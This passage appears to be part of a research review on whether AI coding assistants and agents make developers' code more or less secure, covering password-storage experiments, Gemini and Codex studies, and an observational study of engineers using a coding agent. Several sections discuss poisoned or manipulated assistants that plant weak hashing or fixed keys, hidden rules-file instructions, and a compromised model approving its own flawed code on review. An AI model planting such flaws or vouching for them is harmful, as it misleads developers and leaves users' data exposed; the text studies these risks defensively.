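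The corrected p-value is about 0.0001. People given the security instruction also did better than people given no instruction (r = 0.53, p ≈ 0.006). People given both instructions did better than people told only to use AI (r = 0.63, p ≈ 0.002). They also did better than people given neither, although that difference was only just statistically significant (r = 0.44, p ≈ 0.048).

One sentence about security therefore had a large effect, even on experienced developers with access to AI. Of the 40 people who got the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. But of the 38 people with working programs who did not get it, only six hashed the passwords at all in their first submission, so most of the 31 were probably wrong.

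### Whether the assistants helped

Telling people to use AI had no detectable effect. The groups given this instruction scored slightly lower than those without it, whether or not they were also given the security instruction, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

Yardim and colleagues are more positive about the assistants. In the group with both instructions, the 13 people who used AI averaged 4.6 points on their first submission, and the seven who did not averaged 0.9 (p ≈ 0.014). But participants chose whether to use AI. The seven who didn't had been asked to, and six of them also submitted code that left passwords readable. Perhaps they read the task description less carefully or were less interested in the job. Three of the six said they had believed their first submission was secure, so inattention can't fully explain the result, but the comparison still mixes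 the effect of the tool with differences between people.

Comparing the groups by instruction avoids this problem, but among people told to store passwords securely, the extra instruction to use AI raised the number of AI users only from 11 to 13. A change that small could hardly reveal any effect of the tool, good or bad. The study is therefore strong evidence about the security instruction but weak evidence about AI.

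The researchers also compared their results with those of the 2019 study of freelancers, which predates these assistants. In the 2019 study, first submissions averaged 0.4 points without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. In the new study, they averaged 1.3 and 4.0. Yardim and colleagues take this rise as a sign that AI improved the code, but people in the same two new groups who said they had used no AI averaged 1.4 and 3.7, so nearly all of the rise occurred without it. The new freelancers came from a different platform and worked five years later, and either difference could account for much of the rise.

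Participants may also have used AI less than they normally would. Of the 34 freelancers who did not use AI, 18 said they would have used it outside a study.

### What the students did on screen

The other part of the study took place in a laboratory between August and November 2023, with 21 computer science students. Five or six students received each of the same four combinations of instructions, and all had a similar task for a university social network. The groups are too small to draw firm conclusions from their scores, but the researchers also recorded the students' screens, which gives a much better idea of how an instruction works.

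Most of the students never got the program to save any data, including all five without an instruction and five of the six told only about security. Two of the students told only about security said they had not dealt with it because nothing worked yet. Four of the five students with both instructions had a working program, and all four hashed the passwords. The AI may have helped mainly by getting students far enough along that they had time to think about passwords, though the researchers credit the combination of AI and a security instruction.

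The recordings show students getting knowledge they lacked from the assistants. Two students who received both instructions had not known about salting, but their code salted the passwords. One copied ChatGPT's example and scored 6 points. The other added the salt because ChatGPT repeatedly recommended it, and scored 5.5 points, losing half a point for changing the suggested code.

Some students also led an assistant to replace a secure answer with a weaker one. One asked ChatGPT how to hash a password, and it recommended bcrypt, with a salt and many rounds of hashing. Bcrypt is not part of standard Java, so the student tried to add a library but failed. The student then wrote "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT answered with SHA-256, which is stronger than MD5 but also fast, and left out the salt. The student handed in code worth two points, whereas the first answer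 would have earned six.

Another student also turned down bcrypt to avoid an outside library, but asked for a random salt and got five points with the same hash function. The researchers attribute the weaker choices to trouble with installing libraries, not to a belief that the task forbade them. Both students knew they were supposed to store the password securely, and both hashed it. The instruction had made them want a secure solution, but it didn't help them judge how much security they lost by not using bcrypt.

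A third student had been told to store passwords securely, and ChatGPT recommended hashing and salting without being asked. The student ignored the recommendation and kept trying to get the program to work, but failed. By contrast, the student in the first section who skipped ChatGPT's mention of bcrypt had not been told about security.

The highest score in either part of the study came from a student whose only instruction was to use AI. This student already knew about hashing and salting and looked for advice. OWASP's page on password storage recommended Argon2, a hash function that uses a lot of memory, but had no code to copy. The student read a discussion of Argon2 on the programming site Stack Overflow, asked Microsoft Copilot for Java code that used it, pasted the result and scored seven points. Guidelines can evidently help, but this student looked for them unprompted. For most people,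 a page without a code example is probably another reason to return to the assistant.

### Reminders after the first submission

The reminders to the freelancers fall somewhere between an instruction and a warning. They were general requests for secure storage, but only freelancers who had stored passwords in readable form received them, so receiving one was also a hint that something was wrong.

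A hint was enough for many people. The average score in the group with no instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2 points, above the 4.0 that people told about security at the start averaged on their first attempt. (The paper's text gives 4.6 for that first attempt, but its table shows that 4.6 is the group's final average.) Reminders may work well because they arrive when the program already runs, so the developer has nothing else to fix and improving the password storage is a small job.

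Still, 16 of the 41 people who got a reminder ended up with two points or fewer. Six of them, who had all used Base64, didn't submit again. Base64 rewrites data using 64 ordinary characters. It turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", which anyone can decode without a key. Three of the six were confident that the password was "encrypted", and a fourth believed that the database had encrypted it. Two other people resubmitted after the reminder, and their new versions also used Base64.

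Programmers mistook encoding for hashing before AI assistants existed. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) notes that freelancers in the earlier research often used Base64 for this reason. A reminder to store passwords securely can't do much for programmers who believe they already do. The participants rated their own knowledge of secure password storage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and about half of the 80 had some misconception about it.

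### How the two studies compare

Developers rarely use MD5 unless something steers them towards it. In the 2026 study, two of the 46 freelancers with ordinary assistants submitted code that used MD5. In the 2025 study, 32% of the people notified about insecure recommendations accepted a weak suggestion from an assistant that offered MD5. The two studies recruited different people and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the manipulated assistant influenced even people who had been notified.

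The gap mostly disappears when all weak code is counted. In the 2026 study, 24 freelancers were told to store passwords securely and used an ordinary assistant. Eight (33%) scored two points or fewer on their first submission, and most of these had used SHA-256 without a salt or left the passwords readable. So developers with a bad assistant and a notice may not have done much worse overall than developers with a good assistant and an instruction. The comparison favors the notices, though, because the 32% excludes anyone who rejected the suggestion and then wrote other insecure code.

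### What warnings and instructions can each do

A warning about a particular suggestion gives the developer a fact they may not have. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is too fast for passwords can't work it out just by trying to write secure code. The freelancers who trusted Base64 needed to be told that it is not encryption, and the reminder did not include this. A specific warning could also have helped the student who lost the salt, because the problem appeared at an identifiable moment, when the second answer replaced the first.

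A warning can also contradict the assistant, which matters most when the assistant is wrong. The developer then has to decide which to believe, and the 2025 study suggests that a good many believe the assistant. A warning would presumably work better if it named the flaw, explained the attack in a line and offered a replacement than if it only said the code may be insecure. It would presumably also work better if it appeared before the developer had built anything on the suggestion. Neither study settles whether these guesses are right.

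The bigger limitation of specific warnings is that somebody has to know about the flaw in advance. In an experiment, the researchers know because they planted it. Outside the laboratory, a program could easily search for calls to MD5, but it would also flag harmless uses, such as checking whether two files are identical. Frequent false alarms would probably teach developers to ignore the warnings. If an attacker plants a flaw that no scanner recognises, developers will get no specific warning.

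General warnings about AI don't need a scanner, but they seem to change behaviour less. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed people who use tools that suggest the next edit to a file. Most of the 269 respondents in the final sample said these tools had given them insecure suggestions, but they still often trusted a suggestion because it looked plausible, without checking its security. The insecure MD5 line from the first section looks plausible and is shorter than most secure alternatives.

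Giving developers a security instruction takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing about any particular flaw. The instruction applies to their own code as well as the assistant's, and it can help them catch mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. In the password studies, it worked mostly by making security part of the job. Without it, people tended to ask the assistant only how to make registration work. Yardim and colleagues argue that instructions now shape what developers ask an assistant for as well as what they write themselves.

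That only works if participants pass the instruction on to the assistant. Some copied it word for word, some rephrased it and others passed on only part of the task. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers interviewed professional engineers and then watched them code with AI. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. Glas and colleagues advise developers to write prompts with security in mind and to handle the output carefully. The password studies suggest that the first is much easier to bring about, because one sentence in the task is often enough, whereas checking the output takes knowledge that many developers don't have.

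### When the assistant is the source of the flaw

An instruction to write secure code works only if the developer knows what secure code looks like or the assistant supplies it. An assistant that hasn't been set up to suggest flawed code can do this. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) reports a small test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, in five separate conversations, to store a password securely. Four of the five answers used bcrypt with its standard hashing and salting functions. At the common default setting this earns six points, so a developer who passes on the instruction and pastes the answer will usually do well, even without knowing what a salt is.

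The same instruction may fail completely with a manipulated assistant, because a developer could ask for secure storage, receive MD5, and have no independent way to judge it. The request may even make things worse, since someone who asked for secure code has a reason to believe they received it. This is an inference from the two studies. The 2026 study had no manipulated assistant, so its good results for instructions don't show how well instructions would work against one. A direct test would give some people an honest assistant and others a manipulated one, and tell half of each group to store the passwords securely. If the inference is right, the instruction would help the group with the honest assistant much more.

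In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, people with the poisoned code generation tool accepted 17 of 20 planted flaws on the encryption task, which came with a hint about security, and 16 of 20 on the other tasks. The tasks differed in too many ways for this to be a proper test of the hint's effect, but the hint clearly did not protect them. Even the developer who repeatedly asked the tool for safer code submitted code that used the tool's fixed key.

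An instruction could still help if it sends people to a source other than the assistant. The student who found Argon2 through OWASP relied on an assistant for the code, and a manipulated assistant could have supplied something weak, such as MD5. But the student knew to expect Argon2 and could have noticed the difference. Unlike a bare instruction, guidelines give developers a standard that does not come from the tool, though developers must read them and compare the code with what they recommend.

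These findings depend on a person reading the suggestion before using it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers in 2026 let coding agents run with automatic approval and very little oversight. A warning beside a line of code is useless if nobody reads it. An instruction in the request still reaches the agent, but whether it helps then depends almost entirely on the agent.

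## Assistants with no planted flaw and the effect of experience

Oh and colleagues had no group using unpoisoned versions of their assistants, so they lack the baseline needed to attribute insecure code to the poisoning. Studies of ordinary assistants are the nearest substitute.

Comparing a poisoned assistant with a normal one, rather than with no assistant, can greatly change the measured effect of the poisoning. Suppose 60% of people with a poisoned assistant store passwords insecurely, and 40% of people with no assistant do, a difference of 20 percentage points. If only 20% of people would do so with a normal assistant, the poisoning added 40 points, because it also took away help that people would have had. If 55% would do so with a normal assistant, the poisoning added only five.

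### Developers with and without Gemini

The 40% and 20% in this example are close to real figures from Jost and colleagues, who studied 159 developers from the freelancing platform Upwork. The developers had a median of five years of programming experience and earned $60 each. Of three groups of 53, one could not use AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version, Gemini Advanced, which ran on a different model. The job advertisement left out this comparison because one person in a pilot had quit after being assigned to the group without AI.

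Everyone received a partly built website, written in Python with the web framework Flask, where users could keep a list of links to their other pages. They had two days to write the code for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting links. In the instructions, everyone was asked to pay attention to security and told that users would later be able to make their profiles public.

Two researchers checked each working program for five vulnerabilities and gave it a point for each one it avoided. The five were SQL injection, insecure password storage, cross-site scripting (XSS), cross-site request forgery (CSRF) and improper input validation. In XSS, a page displays a user's text in a way that lets a visitor's browser run it as code. CSRF lets another website make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Improper input validation means the program accepts input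 without checking it, for instance without checking that a link is a valid web address.

Of the 159 developers, 138 handed in a working program. The table shows how many of these programs had each vulnerability.

| | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| XSS | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| CSRF | 96% | 93% | 96% |
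| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

The clearest difference is in password storage, where 19 of 47 programs were insecure without AI and 17 of 91 with it. A chi-square test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.006, or about 0.03 after correcting for the five vulnerabilities in the table. So an ordinary assistant probably helps with this task. If it does, comparing users of a manipulated assistant, like the one that recommended a weak hash for the same task in the MD5 study, with people who have no AI would understate the harm the manipulation does.

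The table also shows why researchers can't borrow a baseline from a different experiment. Without AI, 21% of these developers wrote a database query vulnerable to injection, compared with nine of the ten developers without a tool in the study by Oh and colleagues. Only Jost and colleagues told participants to pay attention to security on this task, and the starting code and participants also differed between the studies.

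### How much experience added

Jost and colleagues analysed the scores with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of avoiding a vulnerability when the other factors stay the same:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·free + β₂·paid + β₃·security experience + β₄·programming experience + β₅·confidence + β₆·workload

Here p is the chance of avoiding any one of the five vulnerabilities. "Free" and "paid" are 1 for people who used that version of Gemini and 0 for everyone else. Security experience is 1 for anyone who reported a course, certificate, job or spare-time project in security, and 0 for everyone else. Confidence comes from a questionnaire about people's own ability to write secure software, and workload from one about how demanding they found the task. Each coefficient β converts into an odds ratio, e^β, and a ratio above 1 means more secure code.

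| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Free Gemini, compared with no AI | 1.31 | 0.88 to 1.93 |
| Paid Gemini, compared with no AI | 1.54 | 1.06 to 2.25 |
| Programming experience (about five more years) | 1.23 | 1.05 to 1.45 |
| Some security experience | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.10 |
| Confidence (one standard deviation higher) | 0.92 | 0.78 to 1.09 |
| Workload (one standard deviation higher) | 1.08 | 0.92 to 1.27 |

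The paper's text gives different figures for two of these, 1.43 for programming experience and 0.75 for security experience. For programming experience, the table's 1.23 is more believable because it fits the reported correlation of 0.2 between years of programming and the security score. A figure of 1.43 would need a correlation about twice as strong.

An odds ratio of 1.23 for five more years of experience is a small effect. The average program avoided 2.05 of the five vulnerabilities, or 41%, which gives odds of 0.41 / 0.59 ≈ 0.69. Multiplying by 1.23 raises the odds to about 0.85, which corresponds to avoiding 46%, or 2.3 of the five. The gain is about a quarter of a vulnerability, with a confidence interval from almost zero to nearly half. The effect is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.011), but a developer with ten years of experience would still be expected to leave more than half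 of these vulnerabilities in the code.

The researchers' estimates don't support very well their conclusion that Gemini cannot fully substitute for programming experience. The odds ratio for paid Gemini, 1.54, is about the same as the regression predicts for ten extra years of programming (1.23² ≈ 1.51). The Gemini estimate is very uncertain, but so is any claim that experience matters more than the tool. The regression also has no term for the interaction between experience and Gemini, so it can't show whether the tool helps beginners more than experienced programmers, which is what substitution would mean in practice.

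### What the missing significance leaves open

The researchers found no significant difference between the three groups (p = 0.077). Paid Gemini appears better than no AI in the table of odds ratios, where its interval lies just above 1, but correcting for the three pairwise comparisons raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.065. The two versions of Gemini didn't differ detectably (p = 0.68).

A non-significant result means that chance could produce a difference of this size. It doesn't show that there is no difference, so the range of plausible differences is more informative. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, users of paid Gemini scored 0.45 points higher than people without AI (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.91), and users of free Gemini scored 0.26 points higher (−0.16 to 0.68).

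These intervals make it unlikely that Gemini did much harm on this task, but they are consistent with Gemini preventing nearly one vulnerability per program. The result therefore doesn't show that AI makes no difference to security.

The researchers could also score only 138 people, slightly short of the 159 they needed. They had planned for a medium-sized effect, which would be a gap of roughly 0.6 points between the best and worst groups. If the true differences are as large as those observed, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result slightly less than half the time.

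Leaving out broken programs can bias a comparison, because the tool can affect who finishes. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 20 of 22 professionals got a difficult Google login task working with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The ten who succeeded without it were probably the stronger programmers. If so, comparing only working programs would set nearly all of the Copilot group against the stronger half of the other group, and Copilot would look worse than it is. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, recommend checking that code works before assessing its security. That is sensible for judging programs but creates this bias when comparing groups of people.

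### Trust in the free and paid versions

Developers trusted the two versions of Gemini about equally. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), general trust averaged 4.85 for the free version and 4.76 for the paid one. Trust in Gemini to write secure code was a bit lower, at 4.20 and 4.06. Neither difference between the versions was close to statistically significant. Developers also reported adopting similar shares of Gemini's suggestions, 57% and 56% on average. Only two participants said they trusted the paid version more because it was paid.

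The most common reason for trusting Gemini, given by 41 people, was that they could check its suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources. Another 17 trusted it because its suggestions were mostly correct or worked as expected. The suggestions with planted flaws in the first section would easily meet that standard. One developer trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

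Participants judged the security of their own code poorly despite checking. All three groups rated it above 5 out of 7 on average, although the average program avoided only two of the five vulnerabilities. The researchers tested whether trust differed between the versions, but not whether the people who trusted Gemini most wrote the least secure code.

### Three early studies that disagreed

That question came up in one of three smaller experiments from 2022 and 2023. The participants in all three were mostly students, and the results differed on whether assistants make code less secure.

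In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and had 14 others work without one. Participants had two hours for short tasks in three programming languages. The table shows how many wrote a secure solution to each of the five tasks the researchers analysed.

| Task | Language | With assistant (33) | Without (14) |
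|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Sign a message | Python | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files in one folder only | Python | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
| Add a student to a database | JavaScript | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Write a number with commas | C | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. The paper describes their code as significantly less secure, which is a bit stronger than its statistics support. A regression pooling all five tasks gives an odds ratio of about 0.53 for having the assistant, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 1.02 (p = 0.056). In separate regressions for each task, no effect of the assistant remained significant after the paper's correction for multiple tests.

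According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote a query open to SQL injection, compared with 7% (one of 14) of those without. But the paper's results table gives 21% (three of 14) for those without, and only that figure fits the other totals for the task. With that figure, the difference between the groups could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3).

The finding about confidence is more consistent. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure answers trusted it less than those who wrote insecure ones, with average trust ratings of 1.5 and 4.0 on the file task. But only four of them solved that task securely, and only one solved the signing task securely, so the exact ratings mean little. The pattern also doesn't show that distrust made people careful, because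 someone who already knows the right answer has good reason to distrust a wrong one.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Lost at C*. Their 58 students had two weeks to write functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves and often make dangerous mistakes. Half of the students had an assistant that ran on a smaller Codex model.

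The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that two groups are the same and looks for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new treatment is worse by more than some margin, and looks for evidence against that. Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%:

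assumption to reject: bug rate with AI > 1.10 × bug rate without AI

For severe bugs per line of code, they could reject this assumption for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to reject it for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). This is stronger evidence that the assistant did little harm than a non-significant difference alone would be.

The result depends on counting bugs per line. Students with the assistant wrote more lines, about 281 on average compared with 248, which lowers their rate of bugs per line. They had a slightly higher number of severe bugs per compiling function, 2.21 compared with 2.09. They also got more functions to compile, so their working or half-working code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290 for the other group. An employer who wants a given set of functions would probably care most about the rate per function,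 which was only about 6% higher with the assistant.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), 25 people, 23 of them students, solved one C problem with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The paper reports that Copilot seemed to help on the harder problem, where the median security score was 54 out of 100 with it and 42 without. But only 18 people had a valid solution to that problem. The average score was about 7 points higher with Copilot, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to 25, so this is hardly evidence of a benefit. Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight did better with Copilot and nine without it.

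Asare and colleagues suggest that on a hard problem, people care more about finding any solution than a secure one, while Copilot's suggestions stay just as secure. This is reasonable, and would also apply to tired or hurried programmers. But if the assistant were poisoned, people under strain would rely on suggestions that contained the flaw, and their code would be less secure.

### Why the results differed

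Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement, but the tasks and languages seem to matter too. The best evidence comes from the study by Perry and colleagues, where the same people using the same assistant did worse than those without it on the Python and JavaScript tasks, but not on the C task. The assistant often answered the C task in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly, so it had little chance to do harm. The other two studies used only C.

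The students in the shopping-list study did use the suggestions, so a lack of influence can't explain its result. Sandoval and colleagues traced 36% of the bugs in the assisted group's code to suggestions and 63% to the students themselves, who had written 60% of the code. For their length, the suggestions had about as many bugs as the students' own code. When people already make a mistake very often, an assistant that makes it equally often changes little. Similarly, injectable queries were already so common in the experiment by Oh and colleagues that the poisoned tools could hardly make them more so.

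Assistants did the most harm on tasks where people could find a safe method by looking for it. On the file task, the people who succeeded either knew the technique or came across it online. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched the web less. This matches the poisoning experiment, where people who started from web pages accepted fewer planted flaws than people who started from generated code.

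The studies also used different models, but a stronger model didn't mean safer code. The smaller Codex model did little harm in C, while participants using the larger one wrote less secure code in Python. Later results are somewhat more favourable to the assistants. The odds ratios for Gemini are above 1, and their intervals barely overlap with the one for Codex. Better models may explain this, but the Gemini study also had different tasks and more experienced participants. All these models are now several generations old, so a poisoning study today needs to measure its own baseline with the same assistant and the same task.

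### Whether people notice ordinary flaws

Programmers seem to accept accidental flaws much as they accept planted ones. Sandoval and colleagues used their recordings to trace a bug in which a program stores the location of a product's name instead of copying the name, and so may later read memory it has already released. The bug was in the final code of 24 of the 29 students with the assistant, and for 17 of those 24 it had first appeared in a suggestion. In some of the other cases, the student wrote the bug first and the assistant then suggested it again elsewhere in the program.

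The 44 professionals in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* also had to say whether they had solved each task securely. None of the programs was fully secure, and the researchers had told everyone that they would assess security. Yet developers disagreed that their solution was secure in only 11 of 88 cases, eight without Copilot and three with it. That difference could be due to chance. The low total matters more, because these developers had good reason to look for problems and still seldom recognised that there were any.

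An ordinary assistant can fix some of its own flaws when asked. The researchers took the saved chats from 38 of the professionals and added a request to review the code and improve its security. On the encrypted connection task, Copilot then corrected 13 of the 14 programs that allowed outdated encryption and 42% of the programs that did not check which server they were connecting to. It did much worse on the Google login task. Only two developers had asked for anything similar themselves, and one of them did not act on the advice.

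There is less evidence on how well people repair existing flaws in code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which 60 freelancers will repair such flaws with and without AI, with hidden tests to catch repairs that only seem to work. In a pilot with eight PhD students, eight of the 16 attempts with AI passed all the security tests, compared with seven of the 16 without it. The pilot was far too small to show whether AI made a difference.

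### Three meanings of experience

The evidence on whether experience protects programmers against bad suggestions depends on the kind of experience, which can be years of programming, training in security, or knowledge of the flaw in question.

Years of programming experience seem to help slightly. Besides the effect in the Gemini study, more years were associated with more secure answers in the pooled regression by Perry and colleagues, though the result was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Among the 44 professionals, programming experience predicted whether the Google login task worked, but it couldn't predict full security because nobody achieved it. Jost and colleagues also cite two studies from before these assistants. One found that years of experience made a difference among 307 GitHub users, and the other found that years of Java experience made no difference among students who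 stored passwords.

The poisoning experiment found no significant correlation, but this is compatible with a small benefit from experience like the one in the Gemini study, because a study needs about 190 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The result does count against the idea that a few more years of experience make programmers reliably safe.

The results for security training seem to conflict. In the study by Perry and colleagues, people who had taken a security class had about 1.9 times the odds of a secure answer (p = 0.049). In the Gemini study, people with security experience scored slightly lower than those without it (1.95 vs. 2.20). One reason may be that Perry and colleagues chose mistakes that introductory security courses commonly cover, so a class prepared people almost directly for the tasks. "Some security experience" in the Gemini study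 was a broad category that could include work unrelated to websites.

Jost and colleagues suggest that security experience makes people overconfident, but their results don't fit that explanation very well. Without AI, people with and without security experience scored almost the same (1.81 and 1.80), and the gap was also small with free Gemini. It comes mostly from paid Gemini, where the averages were 2.00 and 2.68. Each of those two averages is based on only 19 to 31 people, so the gap may be due to chance.

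If the effect is real, it may be because people with no security background accepted good suggestions that others overrode. The copying figures from Perry and colleagues are consistent with this. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 7% for people with it. On the encryption task the figures were 22% and 9%, but there was almost no difference on the other tasks. Reluctance to copy would hurt people when the assistant is better than they are and protect them when it is poisoned. Studies of ordinary assistants may therefore understate how much security experience helps against planted flaws.

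None of these experiments tested whether participants knew about particular flaws. The confidence questionnaire in the Gemini study can't substitute for such a test, because people who felt more able to write secure software didn't write more secure code. The developers' comments are rough evidence of what they knew. Nineteen said they had taken measures against SQL injection, and only 14% of all the programs had that vulnerability. Four mentioned measures against CSRF, and 95% of the programs were vulnerable to it. People may avoid the flaws they know about, but the difference may also reflect how easy each flaw is to avoid. Safe database queries appear in many examples, while protection against CSRF requires an extra component that Flask doesn't include.

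To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who know about a flaw with people who don't on the same task, for instance by asking participants about the flaw after they submit their code.

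## Fourteen professionals observed with a coding agent

In most of the experiments so far, developers wrote at least part of the code themselves, but people who use coding agents often write none. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. That share grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

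The programmer's job is then to describe the task, approve the agent's actions and check the result. In the sessions with Claude Code, a popular coding agent, programmers still interrupted it or pushed back after about half of their prompts. These objections covered any kind of mistake, so they are weak evidence about security. A scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The projects and tasks may have differed too, so the agents may not account for the whole gap.

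### The sessions and the tasks

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Faisal Haque Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The other engineer had no time for the coding task. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model, and newer models may handle the same tasks differently.

The researchers divided the engineers into three groups by when they entered the profession. Six were "Pre-AI" (before 2022), four were "AI-era" (2022 or 2023) and five were "AI-native" (2024 or later). The groups were closer in experience than these labels suggest, since nobody had more than five years. Two of the Pre-AI engineers had two years of experience, which is hard to reconcile with a start before 2022.

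Each session lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including an interview that averaged 35 minutes, so most participants probably had between 10 and 25 minutes to code. They chose one of three tasks, none of which mentioned security, though one person tried all three. Counting that person under each task, six people built a feature that lets users update their profiles, four set up a new project with a page that reports whether the server is running, and six worked on fixing a function that sometimes put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. The function saved every upload under the same temporary name, so two people uploading at once could get each other's files.

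The researchers counted people as catching a problem if they raised a security issue that the task description had not mentioned. The researchers did not plant flaws in the agent's output, so some people had more to find than others, and the paper does not list the problems in each task. A serious mistake is easy to make in the profile task, while a new project with a status page has much less to catch.

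None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt. The paper says this several times, but in one place it says that 12 of the 14 left security out. Two participants, P10 and P12, later caught something (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 40%).

### Reading the code

P10 chose the profile task. The agent's code took the user's ID from the request that the user's browser sends. Anyone can change the number in such a request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. A secure program checks who has logged in. In Python, the difference might look like this:

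```python
# insecure
user_id = request.json["user_id"]
# secure
user_id = session["user_id"]
```

P10 spotted the problem immediately and explained that "there is no check for that, so any user can update the profile". The agent had largely followed the task description, which said that the browser would send the user's ID.

This flaw is harder to see than most in the first section. A reader who knows that MD5 or ECB is insecure can look for those names, but here every line is reasonable and the problem is a missing check. To find it, P10 had to think about who could send the request. Five other people did the same task, and the paper doesn't report that any of them caught it.

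P10 clearly noticed the flaw, but it is less certain that she fixed it. The paper doesn't show her finished code. It quotes her elsewhere as saying "I told it to add an auth check", but doesn't make clear whether she meant this task.

### Asking the agent what else is wrong

P12 worked on the upload function. After the agent had fixed the mixed-up files, he asked it whether there were any other security concerns. It mentioned denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a server with requests until it stops responding. P12 admitted he had not thought of this.

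The researchers count this as a catch, but the agent supplied the knowledge. P12 contributed the question, which is more than the other 12 did. He doesn't seem to have been especially focused on security otherwise, since he said in his interview that if a feature isn't working, "nothing else matters". Other programmers could easily copy his question, which was one sentence long and required no knowledge of any particular flaw.

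There is good evidence that the question works with an ordinary agent. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks in real C and C++ projects where similar code nearby was insecure. The agents often copied the flaw. The researchers then asked three of them to review the code they had just written and say whether it had bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 found the copied flaw in 64.2% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

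Unless asked, the agents hardly ever mentioned the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages, and the other two never did. A programmer who doesn't ask will therefore usually get no warning, even when a simple question would have produced one. The figures cover only flawed code, so they don't measure how often the agents raise false alarms about good code.

### When the agent itself is compromised

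Asking a compromised agent to check its own work probably gives much weaker protection. This is an inference, because P12 used an ordinary agent and Sun and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

The question helps only if the agent can identify the flaw and reports it. If hidden instructions in a rules file led the agent to write insecure code, those instructions will normally still be part of its input when it reviews the code. If poisoned training data led the model to suggest a weak method, the same training may lead it to approve that method. An attacker who manipulates an assistant into recommending MD5 could also make it describe MD5 as secure.

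Asking the model about the code could still sometimes reveal a flaw, because a poisoned model that misbehaves only after a trigger might review the code correctly when the trigger is absent. But the programmer can't tell from a reassuring answer whether the code is safe or the review has failed, and may stop checking in either case.

A review would be more independent if it used a different model in a new conversation without the same rules file. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that AI reviewers may miss the same flaws as the agent they check if both run on the same model. P10's approach of reading the code avoids this problem entirely because it doesn't depend on a trustworthy tool, but the reader has to know what the code should contain.

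### Has security thinking moved to the review?

Bappy and colleagues argue that AI tools move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, rather than removing it. Someone who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide where the user's ID comes from, and that is a natural moment to think about who is allowed to change what. With an agent, the programmer describes the feature and the agent makes that decision, so the programmer's next chance to think about it is when the code is finished. The researchers call this a shift from preventive to reactive security, and they blame tools that encourage people to describe what a program should do and leave security for later.

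The interviews partly support this. One engineer, P3, said that he had become lazy with AI tools, no longer read code line by line, and gave security less priority. But the engineers disagreed about whether AI had made them more or less aware of security, and one said his habits had not changed.

The sessions support the claim less well. If participants had moved their security thinking to the review, the researchers should have seen it there, but they did for only two people. For the other 12, they saw it in neither the first prompt nor the review, so it looks more like these participants never thought about security than like they left it for later.

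The study also has no control group, so it can't show that the agent caused any of this. Programmers working without agents often forgot about security too, including students in the 2017 password study and the developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment who had no AI tool. The preventive habits that agents are supposed to have displaced may never have been very common.

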